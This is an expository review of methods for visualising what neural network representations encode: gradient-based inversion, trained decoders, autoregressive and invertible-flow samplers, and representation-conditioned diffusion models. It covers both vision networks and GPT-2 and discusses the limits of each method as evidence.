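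It is also hard to say when an inverse is wrong. Shu argues that low resemblance to the source is not a failure, and that low re-encoding similarity does not prove an inverse false. Shu instead tests whether the estimated activations are consistent with the source's derivatives. For the quarter of ConvNeXt-B's bird pictures that looked least like their sources, the mismatch was 0.43 with the source's derivatives and 0.72 with another image's. This shows that the method follows the source's computation even when the picture looks wrong. But the test cannot show what the representation contributed, which is what someone studying a feature wants to know. Shu acknowledges that, for a single channel, the theory defines no unique correct answer.

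A test on an untrained network would help show whether the pictures reflect what the network learned in training. If one calibrated the matrices for a network with random weights and the pictures still resembled their sources, the resemblance would be little evidence of such learning. One network's matrices fail on another, but that shows only that the matrices have to match the derivatives.

The method can still be useful to someone who already has the photograph and wants to compare the pictures it produces for two channels. The derivatives are the same for both, so any difference between the pictures comes from the channels. However, the appearance of something in a picture is not enough to show that the layer has retained it.

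### From photographs to GPT-2

Shu also applied the method to GPT-2 small, an early language model, using passages of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). Shu inverted the output of an attention layer at the last token to get an estimated vector for each input token. Each vector's share of the total squared length indicates how much of the information seems to come from that token.

In 72 passages that ended in an ambiguous word such as "bank", the words that settled its meaning received 35% of the total, compared with 16% for randomly chosen words in similar positions. But raw backpropagation separated the two groups almost as well, and the difference between the methods could have been chance. The corrections had a clearer effect on the ambiguous word itself, reducing its share from 51% to 17%. Shu also chose the layer after looking at six, which somewhat inflates the figures.

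A second test used sentences in which a verb should agree with one noun but a nearer noun differs in number. Raw backpropagation gave slightly more weight to the nearer noun than to the verb, and the corrected method reversed this. But the first matrix alone did better than both corrections together. Swapping the derivatives between passages again moved the result towards the passage that supplied them. The cosine was 0.50 for that passage and 0.19 for the passage that supplied the activation.

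GPT-2 reads from left to right, so later tokens cannot affect the activation at an earlier one and should receive zero when that activation is inverted. The most informative result is that the method fails this test. When Shu inverted activations at every position in the passages, about 43% of the total fell on later tokens, while raw backpropagation put nothing there. The fitted matrices act on wave patterns that extend along the whole passage, so they can move a signal to places that had no part in producing it. Shu therefore limits the main claims to activations at the last token, where there are no later tokens. The same spreading could happen in images, where no simple rule would reveal it.

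For one layer's output over the whole passage, replacing each estimated vector with the nearest one in GPT-2's vocabulary recovered 44.5% of the tokens, compared with 2.3% for raw backpropagation. The method needs the passage itself to compute the derivatives, so it can't be used to read unknown text.

### Using the pictures to suggest hypotheses

In the paper on source-grounded inversion, Shu removed groups of channels that seemed to support a prediction. This reduced the network's preference for that prediction more than removing random groups did, in all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size. Shu chose the groups by multiplying activations by gradients, not by looking at their pictures. The experiment therefore confirms that this ranking works, but the result would have been the same if the pictures had been meaningless. The Birman experiment is a better test of pictures because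 it used them to determine which channels to remove.

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, later used the pictures from both inversion methods only to suggest hypotheses, and required every claim about how a network works to rest on measurements of its activations and on interventions with new inputs. Shu's mathematical reason is that the inverses are guaranteed to agree with the gradients that determine a decision only in idealised cases, such as a chain of linear layers that is the same for every input. In real networks the two can differ, and Shu found that the inverses could not replace gradients for ranking which edits to an input would raise or lower an output.

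Shu divided the channels into four large blocks and changed the background texture of bird and pet photographs. The blocks' responses matched one another better within an image than between images. This supports a weaker form of what the pictures had suggested, that channels share information about the scene. Because the blocks were large, the test does not show that every single channel contains the whole scene.

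The cancellation between positive and negative channels also turned out to be less general. To measure it, Shu took the contributions of different parts of the network to the effect of an edit, and divided the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. The contributions partly cancel if this ratio is below 1 and reinforce each other if it is above 1. In 248 of 444 pet photographs, the positive-weight and negative-weight groups partly cancelled, even though the individual channels reinforced each other on balance. In Swin-T, the contributions to the effect of a texture edit reinforced each other, with a ratio of 1.11.

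A more visible background in the class pictures is not enough to show that cancellation is breaking down. In the paper on Local Adjoint Correctors, the background became more visible as Shu corrupted the images, which seemed to show such a breakdown. In the later paper, Shu blurred pet photographs and measured the cancellation in a ResNet-18. Cancellation became stronger relative to the size of the contributions, with the ratio falling from 0.91 to 0.62, but the background's total effect still grew because the contributions themselves had grown. The two experiments used different networks and images, so a breakdown in cancellation may still explain the first result.

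In the most revealing intervention, Shu took two groups of units in ViT-B/16, weakened each group's response to a background edit by 10%, and measured how the edit's effect on two class comparisons changed in 264 new images. Weakening the first group increased the effect on one comparison and reduced it on the other, while weakening the second group did the opposite. The changes were tiny, at most 0.0004 in the network's output scores, but they show that whether a group supports or opposes an edit's effect depends on which output is measured. An inverted picture of either group would be the same for both outputs, so it could not have revealed this.

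## Decoders trained to reconstruct the image

Shu's inversions use the source image's derivatives, which makes it hard to tell what the representation contributed. A decoder avoids this problem because its only input is the representation. It learns from many pairs of representations and images, and can then turn a new representation into a picture in one pass. Anything in the picture that is specific to the source image must have come through the representation. The decoder fills in the rest from what it learned about photographs in general, and it is hard to tell which parts it filled in.

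### Why squared error gives an average

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to minimise the squared difference between an image x and the decoder's output f(φ), where φ is the image's representation. Let m(φ) = E[x | φ] be the average of all natural images with the representation φ, each weighted by how common it is. Splitting x − f(φ) into x − m(φ) and m(φ) − f(φ), then squaring and averaging, gives

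E‖x − f(φ)‖² = E‖x − m(φ)‖² + E‖m(φ) − f(φ)‖²

The cross term disappears because x − m(φ) averages to zero for any given φ. The first term on the right does not depend on the decoder, and the second is zero when f(φ) = m(φ), so the best possible decoder returns the average preimage.

In the two-number example, the average for h = 4 is (1, 3). Each number still has a variance of 0.75, so even a perfect decoder has an expected squared error of 1.5. A badly trained decoder that returned (2, 2) would have an error of 3.5, because (2, 2) is a squared distance of 2 from the average. Someone who saw only the 3.5 could not tell how much of it came from the representation and how much from the decoder.

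The average image is blurred where the preimages differ in detail. An edge stays sharp if it is in the same place in all of them, but becomes a gradual transition about 20 pixels wide if its position varies by 20 pixels. Blur therefore shows what the representation leaves undetermined, provided the decoder is close to the best possible one. Uncertainty about colour is harder to see. If half the preimages show a red car and half show a green one, the average is a dull olive car with crisp outlines, so the colour looks determined when it isn't.

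### What AlexNet's layers retain

The decoder for AlexNet's 1,000 class scores uses three fully connected layers to turn the scores into a 4 by 4 grid with 256 channels. Five up-convolutional layers then each double the grid's width and height and apply learned filters, producing a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. Every AlexNet layer needs its own decoder, and training took between 15 and 60 passes through the data. A trained decoder reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The decoder does not need the network's gradients, so it also works on representations that have none.

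Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked much like the photographs, though deeper layers preserved less of the fine detail. Quality dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer, but the decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects even from the class scores.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's searches lost both in the last layers, but the two findings are compatible. The searches showed that images with objects in different places can have nearly the same scores, while the decoder shows that among ordinary photographs with similar scores, large objects tend to be in similar places. The searches also didn't match the scores exactly, and the small differences may carry the information about position.

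Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of an apple in a photograph and reconstructed each version from its class scores. Removing the five highest scores made little difference to the reconstructions, which suggests that most of the visual information was in the low scores AlexNet gave the other classes. In the first two fully connected layers, giving every active unit the same value left the reconstructions almost unchanged, so most of the information was in which units were active.

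To estimate how much of the image AlexNet's training discards, they also trained autoencoders, letting AlexNet's own weights change to improve the reconstruction. Reconstructions from the higher layers were much better, and those from the fifth layer were almost perfect. Layers of this size can therefore hold far more of the image than they do in a network trained only to classify.

A decoder can also visualise a single unit if all the other activations in the layer are set to zero. For AlexNet's class units, the results looked like averages of all the images in a class, and only some were interpretable. Real images never produce a representation with only one nonzero activation, so these pictures depend on how the decoder behaves outside its training data.

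### Colour from grey images

Decoders can also supply information that the representation cannot contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed three hand-designed descriptors, including HOG, from grey versions of photographs, and trained decoders to reconstruct the colour originals. The decoders often got the colours right, especially for sky, sea, grass and trees. They left some areas, such as people, grey, and occasionally chose the wrong colour.

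This is what an average preimage should look like. Nearly all photographs with a grass texture show green grass, so the average is green even though the descriptor records no colour. The decoders for the three descriptors usually agreed on the colours, so agreement between decoders trained on the same photographs is not evidence that a detail came from the representation.

A better test is to change the detail in the source image and see whether the reconstruction changes with it. AlexNet's class scores pass this test for colour, because the reconstructed apple changed colour when the original did. The grey descriptors must fail it, because recolouring a photograph without changing its brightness doesn't change them.

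### Sharper pictures and the meaning of blur

Squared pixel error can favour a blurred picture over one that looks more like the original. If an image consists of black and white stripes, shifting them by one stripe makes every pixel wrong, while a plain grey image is off by only half as much at each pixel. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) therefore combined the pixel error with two other losses.

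The first, a perceptual loss, compares the activations that the decoder's output and the original image produce in a trained network. These activations are less sensitive to the exact position of details. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) supports this choice, finding that such distances match human judgements of similarity better than SSIM does. The second, an adversarial loss, uses a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the decoder's pictures from photographs. The decoder learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as photographs.

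The new pictures were much sharper, but a detail's sharpness no longer shows that the representation determines it. A cat's whiskers may be sharp because the representation encodes them, or because the discriminator penalises cats without whiskers. When Dosovitskiy and Brox left out the perceptual loss and kept the other two losses, the pictures were sharp but did not show the objects in the original photographs, because any natural-looking image that roughly fitted the blurred average satisfied those two losses.

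The combined loss brought the pictures closer to being preimages. For AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the mismatch after re-encoding was 79% with pixel error alone and 48% with all three losses, compared with 19% for preimage search. Part of the improvement is unsurprising because the perceptual loss used AlexNet itself, but basing that loss on a network trained on video also reduced the mismatch, to 57%. The high mismatch with pixel error alone shows that an average of preimages need not be a preimage. The new decoders still return one picture for each representation, so they do not show which details could have been different, whereas a decoder that returns many samples might.

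### Reconstructing from class scores

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, showed that earlier images reconstructed from class scores were poor largely because of the decoder. They adapted BigGAN, a powerful image generator, to produce 64 by 64 pixel images from a classifier's logits, which are its class scores before conversion to probabilities. The discriminator is trained to assess both whether an image looks real and whether it matches the logits, so a single adversarial loss replaces the three losses used in 2016.

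Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images by the new decoder and a retrained version of the 2016 decoder, both from the same ResNet-152 classifier. They judged the new decoder's reconstruction closer to the original 87.5% of the time. The older decoder scored slightly better on LPIPS, probably because it was trained with a perceptual loss very similar to that metric.

The reconstructions generally preserved colour, texture and background, but not the exact positions or number of objects, or whether the scene was mirrored. Reconstructions of misclassified images still resembled the originals. Teterwak and colleagues infer that the misclassifications come from where the classifier draws the boundaries between classes rather than from a poor representation of the image.

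Training the classifier to resist adversarial examples also improved the reconstructions. People preferred reconstructions from the resistant ResNet-152 to those from the ordinary one 76.5% of the time. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) similarly found that, in most cases, decoders reconstructed enlarged images more accurately from a resistant AlexNet. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that resistant classifiers retain more visual information. Their decoder does not use the classifier's gradients, so better gradients cannot explain the result. But the resistant classifier's logits may contain the same information as the ordinary classifier's, in a form that is easier to decode.

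The reconstructions were much less faithful than they looked. When Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of correctly classified images back through the classifier, only 54% were assigned their original class with the resistant network, and 49% with the ordinary one. The logits certainly contain the class, so a convincing picture can still lose the information most important for classification.

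### Decoders for vision transformers

Training a separate decoder for every layer of a large network takes a lot of computing resources. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small inverse network for each stage, which reconstructs the representation one stage earlier. Running these networks in sequence reconstructs the image. For DETR, a transformer that detects objects, this took 96 million parameters instead of 358 million.

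The chained inverses do not generally produce the average preimage, even though each one is trained to minimise squared error. For DETR's later stages, single decoders trained from the representation straight to the image gave greyish, structureless pictures. The chained inverses gave more colourful pictures with recognisable objects, but their pixel error was higher than the single decoders', and even higher than that of using the dataset's average image every time. Rathjens and colleagues argue that the chained pictures are more useful for interpretation. However, each inverse may have added plausible detail that the representation did not contain.

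For example, a stop sign recoloured green by the researchers was still green when reconstructed from DETR's first stage, but came out red from the later ones. In other reconstructions, a horse faced the other way and a man wearing a tie gained a suit. Rathjens and colleagues say that DETR gradually replaces objects with prototypes. The pictures show that these inverses could no longer recover the sign's actual colour from the later stages, but the red could have come from the inverses themselves, just as green grass came from the decoders for grey descriptors.

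The researchers therefore tested the networks themselves on recoloured images. DETR detected objects as well as before, while an ordinary vision transformer, whose reconstructions had kept the altered colours, classified images less accurately. This confirms that DETR relies less on colour, though it could still retain colour information without using it.

The difference between the two networks seems to come largely from DETR's first stage, a ResNet-50. DETR's reconstructions were still prototypical after the researchers retrained it to classify ImageNet photographs, so object detection was not the main cause. Removing more of the ResNet-50's upper blocks made the reconstructions more faithful to the source image.

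### Comparing encoders and editing their features

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) use reconstructions to rank image encoders, networks that turn images into representations for other systems to use. They trained a decoder for each encoder on 115,000 photographs, then used two other encoders to measure how similar the reconstructions were to the originals.

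SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions than its predecessor, SigLIP, at all four image sizes tested. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, and the researchers attribute the improvement to SigLIP2's additional training tasks, such as predicting hidden parts of an image. This is plausible, but the two models also trained on different selections of data. The researchers' wider ranking of encoders does not isolate the effect of training either, because several of the best encoders took larger images, which give the decoder more patches to work with.

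Their experiments on editing features are more informative. SigLIP2 represents each patch of 16 by 16 pixels as 768 numbers, exactly as many as the patch has colour values. Allakhverdov and colleagues looked for a matrix Q that would turn the features of an image into those of the same image with red and blue swapped. They required that

QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

The first condition means that Q preserves lengths and angles, and the second means that applying Q twice restores the original features. Such a matrix leaves some directions unchanged and reverses others. Swapping red and blue does the same to a pixel, since it leaves green and the sum of red and blue unchanged but reverses the sign of red minus blue.

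They fitted Q to 1,024 images and their colour-swapped versions, then applied it to the features of new images. The decoded pictures were nearly identical to those decoded from images whose colours had been swapped. Q was fitted without the decoder, so this is good evidence that colour has a simple, consistent form in SigLIP2's features. Another linear map, from the features of grey images to those of colour images, worked well for skin, grass and sky, which have predictable colours. As with the grey descriptors, this map supplies typical colours rather than recovering the real ones.

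Other edits may be less reliable, because a decoder learns only from the representations of real images. In *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that small amounts of noise in a high-dimensional representation could cause obvious artefacts. They attribute this to decoders responding strongly to changes that never occur between real images. A strange picture after an edit may therefore be due more to the decoder than to the feature.

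### Representation autoencoders

Since 2025, decoders for frozen encoders have also been used in image generators. Many generators produce a compressed code and then decode it into pixels. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual code with the features of an existing encoder such as DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the decoder with pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses.

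DINOv2 with this decoder scored an FID of 0.49 between reconstructions and originals, better than the 0.62 of SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder trained for reconstruction. MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, scored 0.16. Zheng and colleagues argue that these results disprove the common belief that encoders like DINOv2 and MAE keep only high-level content.

However, FID can miss errors in individual pictures. PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error in which higher is better, is lower for the original design than for SD-VAE. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.9 for the original design, while Liu and colleagues report 25.7 for SD-VAE, which corresponds to nearly five times the squared error for the original design. *DecQ* (2026) also notes lost texture and shifted colours in pictures decoded from frozen encoders.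 The decoded images are realistic and broadly right, but some of their texture comes from the decoder rather than the original image.

Earlier layers contain more of the detail. When Singh and colleagues added the outputs of the last 23 layers of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, PSNR rose to 27.0. The sum is the same size as the last layer's output, so the improvement did not come from giving the decoder more numbers. A simple classifier was about as accurate on the sum as on the last layer alone (85.2% against 85.4%), so the difference in detail would not have been visible from classification accuracy.

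### Separating the layer from the decoder

As in the two-number example, the reconstruction error alone does not show how much of it comes from the representation and how much from the decoder, so layers are hard to compare.

In Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2015 autoencoders, the best reconstructions came from the fourth layer, and those from the first were noticeably worse. But the network computes the fourth layer from the first, so the fourth cannot contain anything about the image that the first lacks. A good enough decoder for the first layer could compute the next three layers itself and do at least as well as the fourth layer's decoder. The fourth layer's decoder was deeper, and Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that deeper networks can learn a better prior.

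Modern decoders have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues improved FID from 0.58 to 0.49 by enlarging the decoder while keeping DINOv2 unchanged. The three sizes of DINOv2 they compared differed by less, scoring between 0.49 and 0.52. Singh and colleagues raised PSNR from 27.0 to 29.1 by training the decoder for longer on more data, with the encoder frozen. Small differences in a ranking of encoders could easily come from the decoder's size or training.

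A powerful decoder can also hide damage to a representation. Rathjens and colleagues replaced 20% of the patch representations in DETR with noise, and the usual inverse filled the gaps with plausible content. When they restricted the last inverse to one patch representation for each part of the image, the overall quality fell, but the damaged patches became easier to identify. A weaker decoder can therefore be better for finding where information is. Using the same decoder design, data and training for every layer makes comparisons fairer but not exact, because one layer may be harder to decode than another that holds the same information.

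### Decodable information that the network does not use

Even a perfect decoder shows only what a representation contains. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that receives three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and its output copies the second unit. A decoder can recover k perfectly from the third unit, but changing that unit does not affect the output.

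Teterwak and colleagues found something similar in a real classifier. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. But in the resistant ResNet-152, doing this changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. Brightening the source image also shifted the logits in a consistent direction. The common level of the logits therefore carries information about the image's appearance.

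Studies of other networks support the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier experiments that removed a property from a language model's representation and measured the effect on behaviour. How accurately a simple classifier could read the property was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depended on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, the count was easy to read from the patches containing the objects, but replacing those patches' representations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though the count was hard to read from them.

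A reconstruction is therefore better evidence of what a network might use than of what it does use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. Changing the colour of the apple photograph also changed AlexNet's classification, so colour was both decodable and used. But that edit affected the whole network, so to show that the colour information in a particular layer matters, one would have to change only that information in that layer.

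## Sampling many images from one representation vector

A conditional generator takes a representation vector and random noise, and returns a different image for each draw of the noise, whereas some decoders return only one image per vector. A perfect generator would sample from all the natural images with that representation, producing common ones more often than rare ones. Repeating Mahendran and Vedaldi's search from different starting points also gives several images, but how often each kind appears depends on the search rather than on how common such images are.

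### One pixel at a time

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained generators for the layers of small image classifiers. Their generator, PixelCNN++, is autoregressive, meaning that it chooses pixel values one after another, each depending on the representation h and the values already chosen. The probability of an image x is therefore a product:

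q(x | h) = q(x₁ | h) · q(x₂ | x₁, h) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂, h) · …

Training raises the probability that q assigns to the image that produced h. Squared-error training is the special case in which q is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and PixelCNN++ allows far more complicated distributions.

The probabilities also give a lower bound on how much information h contains about the image:

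I(x; h) ≥ H(x) + E[log q(x | h)]

H(x) is the uncertainty about the image before h is known. It is the same for every layer, so one can compare layers without calculating it. A poor generator lowers the bound, which makes a layer look less informative than it is.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, samples from the first convolutional layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Samples from the fully connected layer varied much more, but still preserved colours, textures and the structure of objects. The bound fell most between the two convolutional layers, even though the samples looked little different. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains.

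Sampling was most useful in a comparison of classifiers for handwritten digits that had been moved, rotated and resized. One network pooled each channel over the whole image, which should discard position. Its samples showed the digit in different places but with the same style and orientation. A squared-error decoder produced only a blur, which did not show that style and orientation survived. The bound was about 4.5 nats lower than for the same network without this pooling, roughly the information needed to pick one of 90 equally likely positions. Part of this difference could come from how well each generator fitted, because both values are lower bounds.

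Nash and colleagues also passed their samples back through the classifiers. For the first layer on CIFAR-10, a sample's representation was about ten times closer to the target than that of the nearest training image. For the fully connected layer, it was further from the target, at 0.74 against 0.53 for the nearest training image, so some of the variety in those samples must come from the generator's errors. The researchers say they do not know how well a generator matches the true distribution.

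### Splitting an image into what a layer keeps and what it drops

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, tried to calculate explicitly what a representation leaves out, which they call its invariances. They first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses an image into a code c of 128 numbers, and its decoder D turns c back into an image. The code describes the whole image, so it mixes what the studied layer keeps with what that layer discards.

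A second network, t, separates the two. It is invertible: each step changes one part of its input by an amount that depends only on the other part and on h, so the step can be undone exactly. It converts the code into a list of numbers v:

v = t(c; h), and c = t⁻¹(v; h)

Training minimises

½‖v‖² − log |det ∂v/∂c|

The first term pulls v towards zero. The second measures how much t stretches or squeezes the space of codes, and stops t from squeezing all the codes to a single point. At the optimum, v follows the same bell-shaped distribution for every h, so it contains no information about h. Together, v and h determine the code.

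In the two-number example, where h = x₁ + x₂, v can be (x₁ − h/4)/0.87, the number of standard deviations by which x₁ exceeds its expected value. For h = 4, v = 0 gives (1, 3) and v = 1 gives about (1.87, 2.13). To sample images for a real layer, one draws v at random, computes c = t⁻¹(v; h) and decodes c with D.

Rombach and colleagues applied this method to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, with 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. Samples from deeper layers varied more, especially in pose, but if the person in the photograph wore glasses, so did the faces in the samples at every layer. The researchers also edited one attribute of a face at a time and measured how much FaceNet's output changed. Glasses and gender had particularly large effects, so the network may fail to recognise someone who has just put glasses on.

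Keeping v fixed while changing h shows what an attack does to a representation. The researchers made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a Siamese cat so that a ResNet-101 classified it as a mountain lion. They then combined the v of the original with the h of the altered image. As h was taken from deeper layers, the decoded pictures changed gradually from one animal to the other.

The images also remained realistic at every depth. For AlexNet's class scores, their FID was 26.4, compared with 36.1 for Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder. Much of this realism comes from D, which the researchers trained once and used for every layer. Sharing D across layers makes them easier to compare. However, 128 numbers cannot describe every detail of a photograph, and D may fill in a missing detail the same way each time. The detail would then be constant across samples even though the layer does not record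 it.

### How a diffusion model produces a sample

Most recent generators of this kind are diffusion models. To train one, researchers mix a photograph x with random noise ε,

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. A network receives x_t and t, and learns to predict ε by minimising squared error. Generation runs the other way, beginning with pure noise. At each step, subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image. The sampler moves part of the way towards this estimate, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats.

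The network in a conditional diffusion model receives h as well as the noisy image x_t. It is trained with squared error, like the decoders that produce blurred averages, but its samples are sharp. At first x_t is almost pure noise, so the best estimate is the average preimage, which is (1, 3) in the two-number example. As sampling continues, the random noise determines some details, and fewer images fit both h and x_t. By the last steps, the images being averaged are nearly identical. Sampling again with different noise produces an image with different details.

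### The Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model

*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) introduced the best-known tool of this kind, the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM). It was designed to study self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. Most of the networks in the paper are trained to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops or a greyscale copy.

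The vector is usually the output of a ResNet-50 averaged over all image positions, which gives 2,048 numbers. A trained layer reduces these to 512, which enter every block of the diffusion model through conditional normalisation. This adjusts each channel with the same formula as Shu's correctors, but RCDM calculates γ and β from the vector instead of keeping them fixed. As in Shu's correctors, γ and β apply to the whole channel, so the vector can strengthen or weaken a channel's pattern but cannot directly control where it appears in the image.

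The generator that RCDM adapts normally uses classifier guidance, in which the gradient of a classifier pushes each step towards a chosen class. Bordes and colleagues left this out because it needs labels and requires retraining the classifier on noisy images, which would take a lot of computation for self-supervised networks. Guidance would also have made the samples harder to interpret, since a feature common to all of them might have come from the classifier.

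### Reading a set of samples

The vector encodes whatever the samples all share and leaves out whatever varies between them. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) and *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025) both train an RCDM for their own networks and repeat this rule for interpreting the samples in almost the same words.

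The rule holds for a perfect generator, except that samples can also share a feature because nearly all natural images have it. Every sampled dog may have two eyes even if the vector doesn't record the number. Unusual details are therefore better evidence of what the vector records. Most people in photographs do not wear glasses, so if every sampled face has them, they probably came from the representation.

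Real generators can also break the rule in two ways. In the two-number example, a generator that doesn't use h would return points scattered around (0, 0), and a viewer would conclude that h encodes nothing. A generator whose samples don't vary would return (1, 3) every time, and the viewer would conclude that h determines both numbers. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same two extremes for a diffusion model that decodes a learned code. If the model has memorised its training images, each code produces exactly one picture. If the code gives the model no information, it generates images as it would without one.

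Bordes and colleagues demonstrated the first failure in an experiment. They took vectors from street-scene segmentation masks, which are flat coloured maps of where each object is, and gave them to an RCDM trained on photographs, which reproduced the masks badly. A second RCDM, trained on such masks, reproduced them almost exactly from the same kind of vector, so the vectors did contain the information. Variation between samples is thus weak evidence that information is missing from the vector, especially for images unlike those the generator learned from. The reduction to 512 numbers could hide information in the same way.

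The variety among the images also depends partly on training. Two photographs almost never have the same 2,048 numbers, so training usually provides only one image for each vector. The generator learns which details can vary by treating similar vectors alike, and how similar they must be depends on the generator. "Encoded" in the reading rule therefore means that this generator can recover the information, to whatever precision it achieved.

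Other generators control the variety of their samples more directly. *Instance-Conditioned GAN* (Casanova, Careil and colleagues, 2021) gives its generator one image's vector but trains it to produce images like the 50 training images with the most similar vectors. If those neighbours show dogs in different poses, the samples will too, even if the vector records the pose precisely. The method is therefore useful for generating varied pictures but unsuitable for the reading rule. When Bordes and colleagues conditioned this model and RCDM on the same self-supervised vectors, RCDM's samples were much closer to the target in representation space.

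### Whether the samples match the vector

To test RCDM, Bordes and colleagues generated samples from the vectors of ImageNet validation photographs and passed the samples back through the encoder. They then ranked all 50,000 validation photographs by how close their vectors were to each sample's. The photograph that supplied the vector should rank first. Its average rank was 1.00 for DINO and 1.16 for SimCLR, both self-supervised networks, and 5.65 for a network trained with labels. The researchers attribute the difference to training with labels, which gives photographs of the same class similar vectors, so a small error can change their order.

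A rank of 1 means only that no other validation photograph is closer to the sample than its target is, and the two could still be some distance apart. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, measured this distance for 200 photographs using a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The average squared distance from the target vector was 277 for the vector of an RCDM sample and 71 for that of the nearest other real photograph.

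Their own method, which uses gradients to guide an existing diffusion model towards the target vector, scored 8.6 and takes about two and a half hours per image. Shirahama and colleagues also kept the best image from each run as judged by this same distance, which makes their score look better. The comparison covers the kind of network on which RCDM already did worst, and half of the photographs came from a dataset RCDM was not trained on. The comparison still raises a serious problem for the reading rule, because samples that do not have the target representation cannot reliably show what that representation leaves undetermined.

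Bordes and colleagues report an FID of 19.0 for RCDM, slightly better than the 20.8 for Casanova and colleagues' generator. They generated the images for this test from the vectors of random training photographs with a little noise added, so the score does not measure how well RCDM reconstructs a particular image.

### What self-supervised networks retain

A self-supervised network usually has two parts during training. The backbone produces the representation that people later use. The projector, a small network on top of the backbone, produces the output that training pushes to be the same for altered versions of the same photograph. Researchers discard the projector afterwards because classifiers work better when trained on the backbone's output, by about ten percentage points in the networks Bordes and colleagues compared.

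Their samples suggest why. The backbone samples stayed close to the original photograph, down to the pose and size of the animal, while the projector samples varied widely. When the researchers enlarged the subject of the photograph, removed the colour or changed the background's colours, the backbone samples changed to match, despite the training for invariance, but they did not reflect a vertical shift. The projector samples generally still reflected the subject's size but mostly lost the colours.

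As with the recoloured apple, output that changes with the source is stronger evidence than a single set of samples. The result also contradicted the common belief, recalled in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), that decoding pixels from self-supervised features was impractical because of the invariances learned in training. The contrast between backbone and projector does not hold for every network, since Barlow Twins' projector retained almost as much as its backbone apart from colour.

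Self-supervised vectors also preserved more of the background and the object's style than vectors from the network trained with labels. However, *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) found that self-supervised networks memorise parts of individual training images, and that this content can be visualised. If the input is a training photograph, a detail that appears in all the samples may therefore be one the encoder memorised, not one that was visible in the input. Bordes and colleagues mainly used validation photographs, which reduces this risk.

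In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a dog to make each network's classifier label it a lion. For the network trained with labels, changes too small to notice turned the dogs in the samples into lions. For the self-supervised networks, the samples still showed dogs until the alteration was plainly visible. The paper shows only a few images from this experiment, and the attack took a single gradient step, so a stronger attack might succeed on these networks too.

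RCDM also helped to diagnose a failed training run. A self-supervised network had been trained only on different crops, without colour changes. A classifier using its vectors reached 95% accuracy on training images but only about 20% on new ones. Images sampled from these vectors matched the colours of the original but not its shapes. The network had apparently learned to recognise photographs by their colours, which is enough to match two crops of the same picture.

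### Changing part of the vector

Sampling can also show what an edited vector represents. Bordes and colleagues took a photograph of a dog wearing clothes and found the photographs with the most similar SimCLR vectors. They identified the entries that were most often nonzero in these neighbours' vectors and set them to zero in the original vector. The samples then showed various clothes and no dog. When they instead filled those entries with values from the vector for a photograph of another dog, without clothes, the samples showed the second dog wearing clothes.

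The procedure removes whatever the neighbours happen to share, so these entries don't necessarily encode "dog". Only one of the dogs in this set wore clothes, so the clothing remained. With another photograph, the same procedure removed the background and left the dog. The generator also has to extrapolate, because no photograph produces a vector with these entries missing.

Correlations in the data can also affect an edit. In *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) added the average vector of all bald faces in a dataset to the vector of one face. This sometimes changed a woman into a man, because most of the bald people in the dataset were men. The average vector includes everything typical of those faces, so the change does not show that the encoder represents baldness and gender as the same feature.

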